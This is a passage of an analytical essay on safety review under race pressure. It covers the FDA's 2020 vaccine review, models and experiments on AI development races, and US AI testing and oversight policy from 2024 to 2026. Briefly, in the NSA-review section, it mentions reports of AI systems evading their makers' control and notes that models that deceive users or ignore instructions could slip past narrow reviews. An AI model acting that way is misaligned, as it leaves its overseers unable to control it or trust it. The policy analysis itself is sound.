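Trump had publicly hoped for a vaccine before election day. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, later told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, wanted the agency to shorten the timetable as much as possible. The subcommittee's 2022 report gives the fullest account of what followed. In September the FDA sent its formal guidance to HHS and the White House for clearance, and officials at both objected to the two-month follow-up period. Hahn refused to change it, arguing that the press would report any change and that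 public confidence would fall further. On 23 September Trump called the guidance "a political move" that the White House might not approve.

The heads of nine companies had already promised on 8 September, in Pfizer's *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge*, to seek authorisation only after showing safety and efficacy in a phase 3 trial that met the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. Dyer (2020) reported that seven industry chiefs had written an open letter a week earlier opposing political considerations. The pledge did not specify a length of follow-up, so if the White House had forced the FDA to lower its standard, a company could have applied early without clearly breaking its word.

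The FDA bypassed the White House by describing the two-month rule in an appendix to briefing papers that it had to publish for a 22 October meeting of its outside vaccine advisers. It released the papers on 6 October. Hahn told the White House they were coming out but did not ask for permission. Meadows phoned later that day to say the formal guidance was now approved. Trump called it "another political hit job".

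The subcommittee's majority had a political interest in this account, but it relied heavily on Hahn's testimony and on messages written at the time. Two administration officials, however, said in GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020) that the White House had reviewed the guidance but not blocked it. Their claim is hard to reconcile with Trump's remarks on 23 September.

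Hahn risked his job, and Slaoui publicly promised to resign if there was undue interference, according to a headline in Becker's Hospital Review's *Science will come 1st in race for coronavirus vaccine*. The companies could lose public trust in all their products, and Trump could lose an announcement that might help him win re-election.

### Authorisation, and the harms found afterwards

On 9 November Pfizer announced that its vaccine was more than 90 per cent effective, based on 94 cases of Covid-19 in the trial. With equal groups, effectiveness is

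1 − (cases among vaccinated people ÷ cases among people given a placebo),

so no more than eight of the 94 can have been in the vaccinated group. Pfizer still waited for its two months of safety data and applied on 20 November. The FDA's advisers discussed the application in public on 10 December, and that evening Hahn told Meadows that the agency would authorise the vaccine. The next morning Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn release it at once. According to press reports, Meadows told Hahn to resign if the FDA had not authorised it by the end of the day. The FDA did so that night. Since it had already made its decision, the threat probably changed the timing by no more than a day or so.

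Moderna's authorisation followed on 18 December and Johnson & Johnson's on 27 February 2021. The first two vaccines were each about 95 per cent effective in their trials.

Soon after vaccination began, doctors reported severe allergic reactions. By January 2021 the national reporting system had recorded 11.1 cases per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. More than 70 per cent of them began within 15 minutes, so clinics could catch most by watching people briefly after the injection. At Pfizer's rate, a trial that vaccinated about 22,000 people would have expected

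22,000 × 11.1 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.24

cases per round of injections. The real chance of seeing one was lower still, because the trial excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines.

Two other rare harms emerged later in the same way. In April 2021 federal agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six reports of unusual blood clots among about 6.8 million recipients. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. That June the FDA warned of heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. It was most common in young males after the second dose, with roughly one reported case per 25,000 second doses among those aged 12 to 29.

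Longer follow-up would hardly have helped find these harms, because they usually appeared within days or a few weeks of vaccination. The trials were very large by ordinary standards but still too small to detect them reliably. FDA officials knew about this limit in advance. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's vaccine centre, said in October 2020 that the two-month rule was "not perfect" and that the agency would therefore keep monitoring safety after release (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*).

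### Was the review too slow or too hurried?

Trump told Hahn that he wanted vaccines approved quickly to save lives, and that is a serious argument whatever his electoral motives. By 5 February 2021 the United States had counted 449,020 deaths from Covid-19. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA, whose review took three weeks. Starting vaccination earlier would probably have saved some lives, particularly in nursing homes. But a shortage of doses also limited the early campaign. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury notes was about ten times too high. By 31 January companies had released only 63.7 million.

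Some Republicans suspect that Pfizer deliberately held back its results until after the election. A House committee has investigated the allegation, which is based on remarks that a former Pfizer scientist, Philip Dormitzer, allegedly made to colleagues at his next employer. Dormitzer denies the allegation. Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data* quotes him as saying that his team did "everything we could" to reach the FDA as early as possible. Earlier results might have affected voters, but the follow-up rule would still have prevented authorisation by 3 November.

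Others thought two months was too short. At the October meeting, Sheldon Toubman, the advisers' consumer representative, pointed out that the World Health Organization recommended three months, according to RAPS's *FDA's COVID-19 vaccine adcomm raises questions*. The FDA generally requires at least six months of safety data for full approval. Krause and Gruber accepted that two months could not show how long protection would last, but defended it as the shortest period that gave some confidence, given the emergency and how effective the vaccine would have to be.

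Another complaint is about the full approval of Pfizer's vaccine in August 2021, under President Biden. The Federalist's *Biden Admin Ignored Vaccine Safety Protocols To Fast-Track Its Covid Shot Mandates* (2024) cites a House subcommittee's finding that FDA leaders, to meet a White House deadline, removed reviewers who had raised concerns. If the finding is right, the protections of 2020 had weakened within a year. But The Federalist is a conservative outlet and the subcommittee was Republican-led, so the account needs the same caution as the Democratic report on 2020.

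### Why the review held

The FDA's legal powers alone can't explain why it held firm on vaccines, because it had the same powers when it handled convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients. Officials at the National Institutes of Health doubted that the evidence was good enough, and Trump complained about the delay. The FDA authorised plasma on 23 August 2020, the day before the Republican convention. Hahn then told reporters that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 sick patients. His figure was a relative improvement in survival among certain patients given plasma rich in antibodies, compared with others given weaker plasma. He apologised the next day. The FDA might have authorised plasma without any pressure, and a lower standard was reasonable for people who were already ill. Even so, the same commissioner was much less careful with plasma than with vaccines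 six weeks later.

One difference was that the FDA had told the vaccine companies what evidence it wanted while they were designing their trials, and published its criteria before anyone had seen a result. These included data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people and at least five severe cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group. Mezher (2020), in *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*, reported some flexibility, since Marks would accept a median follow-up of seven weeks. Once the criteria were published on 6 October, a larger cut to the follow-up period would have been obvious to everyone.

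The outside advisers' public meeting gave the FDA an established way to publish the rule while the White House was holding up the formal guidance, and the White House approved the guidance within hours. This is better evidence that a safeguard worked than the pledge is, because the pledge's effect is harder to isolate. The companies would probably have complied anyway, because they had reputations to lose even though federal law protected them from most lawsuits over the vaccines. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who sat on Pfizer's board, said he could not imagine a company challenging the agency's role.

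Hahn could also argue that safety review served the mission, because a vaccine can't end an epidemic if healthy people refuse to take it. DuPont had been able to keep its spare fuel tubes at Hanford for a similar reason. The villagers downstream of Mayak lacked the influence of people who could refuse a vaccine, because the Soviet Union could make plutonium without their trust.

The FDA was only partly the kind of independent technical authority that the Columbia board had wanted. It is part of HHS, which was also running Warp Speed, and the president can dismiss its commissioner. Hahn later said that the government should seriously consider making the agency independent of HHS. Both vaccines of December 2020 far exceeded the FDA's minimum of 50 per cent effectiveness, so the agency did not have to disappoint the White House a second time. A borderline result would have been a much harder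 test of its independence.

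## Models and experiments on whether racing raises risk, 2016 to 2026

Even a close comparison, such as the one between the FDA's 2020 decisions on plasma and vaccines, cannot isolate the effect of mission framing, because the two products differed in their patients, evidence and rules. Mathematical models and experiments let researchers change one factor while holding the others constant. Researchers have built many models of technology races but have run few experiments on people.

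### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model, still cited in later work, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

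A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and that each capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains ε × se/μ. Against that, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

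se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne),

or s = 1 where the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 1 gives s = 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance of disaster, while an enmity of 0.5 gives s = 1 and no chance of disaster. The two cases involve the same technology and differ only in how the teams feel about losing.

This makes e a reasonable stand-in for dominance framing. Andreessen's claim that a Chinese victory is the greatest risk of AI implies an e of 1 or higher. If Buck quoted him correctly, Compton preferred slavery under the Nazis to a chance of ending mankind, which implies an e below 1. Framing can change only the e that people believe in, and some rivals really are terrible. But even when two teams are right to set e at 1, each can expect a value of only 0.25 from the race, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions.

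The fall from 50 per cent to nothing is the model's most striking result and also a fragile one. An enmity of 0.6 already brings the risk back to 17 per cent. The result also depends on the teams' ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues derived formulas for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
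|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, but usually by much less than the famous example suggests. Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners.

The model leaves out urgency framing, since it has no deadline and a team that delays loses only its lead. It also leaves out dissent and safety review, because it treats each team as a single decision maker who knows exactly how much risk it is taking. That assumption fits the four men who chose to save the uranium at Mayak in January 1949 fairly well, but it doesn't fit NASA's managers in January 1967, who never chose a low s for their launch-pad rehearsal and failed to see the danger of fire. The model also assumes that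 every team suffers equally from a disaster, whereas at Mayak the harm fell mostly on people who had no say in the decision.

### Later models: safety progress, secrecy and prizes

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that safer technology may not make a race safer. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker and safer one, or wait. In one worked case, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If using the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster, both states always use it. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind may choose to wait. Above 20 per cent, the leader may also choose to wait.

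A safety advance that cut the risk of each use from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore move both states from waiting to full use and raise the chance that the race eventually ended in disaster. Economists call this risk compensation. Once the technology is safe enough that everyone is already using it, further improvements do reduce the total risk. In this model, greater enmity either increases the danger or has no effect.

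Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a more hopeful result about safety research in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, a safety threshold rises at a steady speed, and two firms run no risk until the leading one passes it. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to sustain "pacing", in which the leader waits for safety to catch up. The main difference between the two models is that safety progress makes a reckless act less dangerous in Stafford and colleagues' model, whereas it lets cautious firms grow faster in Fudenberg and Koh's. Real safety research probably does some of both. But even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, no rate of safety progress can rule out a race by itself.

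The models also give different results on secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals raises the risk, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other. A project that lasts for years looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms watch each other and adjust.

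In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is likely to decide them. They also note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, and they illustrate this with the race for the atomic bomb. The physicists who feared a German head start did overestimate Germany, at least by the end of 1944.

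Racing can reduce safety even without government involvement. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. If the market is large enough, the companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

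Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of the danger comes from the contest itself. He considered three AI companies moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power they give to research, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1 per cent. The outcomes differ because each company wants the commercial prize for arriving first and counts only its own part of a danger that threatens all three. Gan attributed about 65 per cent of the difference in risk to the prize, or 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

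These numbers describe a scenario, and Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a forecasting group's worked example. He then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose the speed he had assumed, which makes it less surprising that the contest explains so much. The more robust lesson is that requiring more safety work without limiting speed can still leave a high risk. When every company had to give 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, five times the assumed level, the risk was still 53.6 per cent, because each company gained as much as before from going faster.

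### What people do in experiments

The closest test on people is the two-player race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The researchers recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units but could lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

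The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People did not play significantly safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The positive findings come from a later search through 2,888 decisions. The clearest is that players copied each other. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by a factor of about

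exp(0.607) ≈ 1.8.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers excluded players' first moves. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play (an estimated −0.296 + 0.466 = +0.17 in log odds).

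The experiment is decent evidence that people in a race respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, but it can't show that the race made them take more risk than they would have taken alone. Every pair was in a race, so there is no comparison group without a rival. Unsafe development also paid 1.4 units more in every round whatever the rival did, and a player could have chosen it for that reason alone. Earlier laboratory contests that the researchers review suggest that racing might have increased risk-taking. Participants in those contests often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize, though the effect varied with the rules and the people.

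*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a survey experiment that did vary the framing, but it measured opinions. Some of the 2,000 Americans surveyed read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or an appeal to common humanity from the physicist Stephen Hawking. The message about staying ahead changed little. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the country should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent.

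This result is only limited evidence that dominance framing is weak, because everyone in the survey, including the people who saw no article, had first read that "an AI arms race is beginning". The comparison therefore misses any effect of that sentence. About seven more years of talk about China do not seem to have persuaded most voters to put the race first. According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most of those it surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. However, an engineer who signs off tests, and whose colleagues and salary depend on the project, may respond differently from voters.

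Neither experiment measured dissent or safety review. The players had no colleagues who could object and no reviewer who could stop them. Research in ordinary workplaces could fill part of this gap by testing whether production pressure leads staff to report fewer hazards, or whether employees break rules because they think it will help their employer. Managers at Mayak reportedly hid spare plutonium to cover shortfalls, which suggests why both questions matter. But workers in an ordinary factory are not told that their country may not survive if they miss an output target, so even firm answers would not show how a national mission affects safety.

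No experiment appears to have isolated the effect of national-mission framing. Such an experiment would give two groups of engineers the same task, deadline, pay and hidden hazard, but tell only one group that the nation depended on the result. Researchers could then compare how often each group skipped tests, raised objections and stopped work. This could show whether the words alone change behavior, though a laboratory could not reproduce the fear of losing a war.

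### Can talk of a race create one?

In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) argues that describing AI as an "us versus them" contest wins government support but also gives China a reason to join a risky race.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues can show how this might work. They assumed that all teams feel the same enmity, but the same reasoning applies to two teams that differ. With μ = 1, each team cuts its safety until

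chance of winning = (1 − g) × [own s − (1 − own e) × rival's s],

where g is the gap between the two safety levels. If both teams have an enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety. Now suppose that one team comes to believe that losing would be as bad as a disaster, so that its e rises to 1, while the other stays at 0.5. Their safety levels fall to about 0.68 and 0.78, and the chance of disaster goes from zero to 28 per cent. The second team wants exactly what it wanted before. It cuts corners because its rival has become reckless, which makes it more dangerous to let the rival win.

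Distrust between rivals can also lead to disaster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a dangerous technology, each of which suspects that the other may be unwilling ever to stop. If trust is low enough, disaster is certain in every equilibrium, even when both firms are willing to stop. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. A government or company that persuades people that a rival will never stop could therefore help cause the race it warns about.

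This result holds only where the danger is high enough that each firm would stop if the other did. Where the danger is low compared with the profits, firms carry on whatever their rivals do, and talk makes no difference. Much of the disagreement about race rhetoric is about which of these situations AI companies are in. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If they meant it, their problem is at least partly one of trust, but their statements are weak evidence because it is easy to favour a pause that nobody expects to happen.

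Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies use a supposed arms race with China to justify looser limits on risk in military systems, and that the resulting unreliable systems would weaken the country they are meant to protect. Their best evidence that a race need not loosen risk limits is the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped to found risk analysis during the nuclear arms race. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the ordinary risks of daily life. But Starr was writing about civilian power stations, and the same arms race produced the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, which contaminated the surrounding region with radioactive waste.

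The obvious reply is that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". On this view, a country that stopped talking about a race would still be in one and would be less ready for it. Even *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which attacks at length the use of race rhetoric to argue against regulation, accepts that AI poses real national security problems.

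Part of this dispute is about what to call competition in AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has so many civilian uses. Many accept "technology race" and agree that it could include a true arms race in military AI.

The reply convincingly rebuts the claim that rhetoric created the competition. Companies would want to be first even if no politician mentioned China, and in Gan's model a commercial prize alone is enough to produce a dangerous race. The reply is a much weaker defence of the rhetoric itself, since words can still raise enmity and lower trust between existing rivals. Higher enmity is dangerous across the models, but nobody has measured how much a speech or slogan changes it. The arms race that followed Hiroshima suggests that actions may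 matter more, since Stalin began his crash programme only after the United States had used the bomb.

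## How governments made AI a national mission, 2024 to 2026

American officials' statements and orders on AI since late 2024 are well documented. They first recommended that the country race to develop AI, and later gave an instruction to handle risk as if the country were at war. Their actions were less consistent than their language. They dropped some safety requirements and kept testing voluntary, but in June 2026 they forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw models from public use.

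### From a recommendation to a wartime footing

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the programme would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. That wording makes acquiring AGI the whole purpose, with no mention of a risk that would justify stopping. Critics replied that the commission had little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. The commission could only advise, and President Biden's own policy was mixed. In his national security memorandum of October 2024, he promised to keep the American lead in AI but also asked a new government institute to test models before release if their developers agreed.

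On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, ending a legal requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. In July the White House published an AI action plan titled "Winning the Race" (Crossan and Franco, 2025, *Genesis Mission Seeks to Bolster Scientific Discovery, National Security, Energy Dominance*). The House Republican Policy Committee summarises its aims as faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in AI diplomacy and security. Despite its title, the plan also called for government tests of frontier models for national security risks and for research on how to understand and control AI systems.

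The Genesis Mission order followed in November. In the Federal Register text, Trump said that America was in "a race for global technology dominance" and promised "dramatic acceleration", without weighing speed against risk.

In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy for his department, which the administration also calls the Department of War. "We must accept", he wrote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment means how reliably an AI system does what people intend. In terms of the inequality D > Δp × H from the first section, Hegseth declared that D, the loss from delay, is the larger side for every project, without estimating either side. He may be right about many projects, since a program that drafts letters can do little harm. But one of his seven priority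 projects covers AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a failure could kill people.

The memorandum also changed who can waive requirements. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and told them to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. The under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board, also receives monthly progress reports on the priority projects. Giving the power to waive requirements to someone who tracks the schedule is almost the reverse of having an independent technical authority.

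Under Hegseth's measures of success, project leaders must report how fast they deploy AI, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their mission. He did not ask for a count of failures or near misses. He wanted suppliers to make their newest models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. He also ordered that contracts allow "any lawful use" of a supplier's AI, which led to a dispute with Anthropic.

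The board's power has limits. It can't waive laws, and Congress created an independent office in 1983 to test weapons under realistic conditions. But in May 2025 Hegseth had ordered that office to cut its staff by about half. A list of the requirements the board has waived would be much better evidence of changed practice than an instruction to remove barriers.

### What the Genesis Mission contains and omits

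The Genesis Mission is meant to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one platform, where AI agents can test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. Its goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 240 days to review the government's capacity for robotic laboratories. He had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to "seek to demonstrate" the platform on at least one challenge, if Congress provided the money. That deadline was much softer than Churchill's demand for two squadrons by October, and the government had not promised the public that it would meet it.

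Private companies are deeply involved. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. By July 2026 its partners had promised more than $800 million, according to the department's regularly updated overview, *The Genesis Mission* (2025). That month its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) listed 278 awards. Universities led 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 (7 per cent) and nonprofit organisations four. Companies nevertheless made up 157 of the 342 institutions taking part. In October the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) listed 12 new, larger awards worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each, and gave a first-year total of 297 projects.

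The order's comparison of Genesis to the Manhattan Project fits the programme's ambition much better than its organisation. The Manhattan Project had one product and one general in charge, while Genesis pays for work on fusion, enzymes, microchips and quantum computers. Its nearly 300 grants, chosen by merit review and mostly led by universities, look more like ordinary science funding.

The order is detailed on security. It requires strict control of access to data, compliance with rules on classification and exports, cybersecurity standards for outside partners, and "the highest standards of vetting" for users. It does not require testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, and it gives nobody the authority to stop an experiment. The energy secretary must report every year on six subjects, which include the platform's capabilities, scientific results and partnerships, but not accidents or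 near misses. The report goes to the president, so outsiders may never see it.

These omissions left existing rules in place. Trump told officials to carry out the order within the law, and national laboratories already have rules on radiation, chemicals and worker safety. It is less clear whether those rules cover new uses of AI. One October project will build AI tools to design particle accelerators and run them autonomously. Radiation rules apply to an accelerator whoever operates it, but a reviewer who assumes a person is at the controls could miss a fault in the software. NASA's list of hazardous tests had a similar gap before the Apollo fire.

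The largest July award, $60 million over three years, is for AI that would help to build nuclear facilities "faster and safer" and cut operating costs. Speed and safety can improve together, since software can find errors that tired engineers miss. The July announcement also refers to a "rigorous merit review", but such a review is for choosing which science to fund, not for checking whether a later step in the project is safe to take. Individual contracts may add such checks.

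Darío Gil, who leads both Genesis and the department's science office, told Zhang in November 2026 that reports of his office diverting research funds to the mission were wrong. He is not a neutral source, but his denial is not evidence that the reports were right. The Atomic Energy Commission once paid for its favourite reactors partly with money from safety research, so the laboratories' budgets for safety work are worth checking.

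### New names for the official testers

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after an international summit in November 2023. In August 2024 the American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

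In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both new names dropped the word "safety", but the British change was mainly one of emphasis. The British institute had always tested models for help with weapons and hacking, and continued to do so. Britain had set it up as a research body instead of a regulator, so both before and after the change it relied on companies' consent and could not delay a release.

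The American centre has changed more, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still running the centre part-time. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began to ask why. The centre is the main US civilian office for testing frontier AI, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The $60 million nuclear award alone comes to $20 million a year, twice the centre's budget.

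Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. Direct access to top leaders did little for NASA's safety officers before the Apollo fire, and no law requires the centre to perform any task. The White House did not answer specific questions about the officials' account.

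NIST still tests AI models. In July 2026 it announced a new platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Such data makes the grades more trustworthy because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. But a good performance grade does not show that a model is safe.

### A voluntary review run by an intelligence agency

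Part of the testing role has moved to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), under which officials create classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

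This kind of review can find problems, but reviewers cannot make a company fix them. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that major developers could refuse to take part, the definition might be too narrow, and the time might be too short. It also saw a continuing shift from AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

The narrow threshold may matter most, because a model that deceives its users or ignores instructions would escape the review if its hacking skills fell below it. This was a real possibility, since by September 2026 there had been alarming reports of AI systems evading their makers' control. Officials gave priority to the harm an enemy could do, as with the wartime magnetron.

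The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models have reached it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. But they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and, as a customer of the developers, wants new models quickly. The proposal would therefore protect the reviewers from the developers' influence much better than from the department's.

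Secrecy makes all this hard to judge. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that officials finished the framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or when companies would start. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed the framework in order to write its own rules. Officials have good reasons to hide the test questions, which may describe real methods of attack, but they could still publish the standard itself, as the FDA did for vaccines in 2020.

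Some developers wanted more than this. On the day of the order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, The Decoder reported. It wanted the American testing centre to do the work. The request was partly in OpenAI's interest, since a leading company can afford such tests more easily than a small rival, but it conflicts with the idea that every company in a race resists review.

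Trump chose self-policing instead. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its standards are voluntary (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The vaccine makers' pledge of 2020 was also voluntary, but it left the final decision to a regulator that could reject their vaccines.

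### The government stops a company's models

The government can still stop a model when it wants to. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities in June 2026. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports that the administration applied export controls to two models, Fable and Mythos, and calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic itself had drawn attention to Mythos's hacking abilities in April.

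This case is an exception to the account of a government that puts speed first. Officials set back a leading American developer in what they called a race with China, apparently because its product was dangerous. But it is a poor example of stop authority as a safeguard. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and officials used them after the models had reached the public, whereas the US Navy certifies a submarine before it sails.

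The think tank argues that the episode is an "implicit threat for all future frontier AI models", which makes the testing programme "voluntary" in name only. If so, more companies may submit their models for review. But the threat also gives companies a reason to keep worrying results to themselves, because Anthropic lost the use of its models after announcing what one of them could do. It should become clearer which effect is larger when the next developer finds a similar ability in its own model.

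### What government partnership has added

A private company can't properly test its AI models for knowledge useful to nuclear bomb makers on its own, because the facts that make an answer dangerous are often secret. In 2024 Anthropic began to let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, examine its models for such knowledge. The two then developed a classifier, a program that separates harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from worrying ones. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was right 96 per cent of the time in early tests. Those tests used artificial conversations, so the classifier might do worse with real users who disguise what they want.

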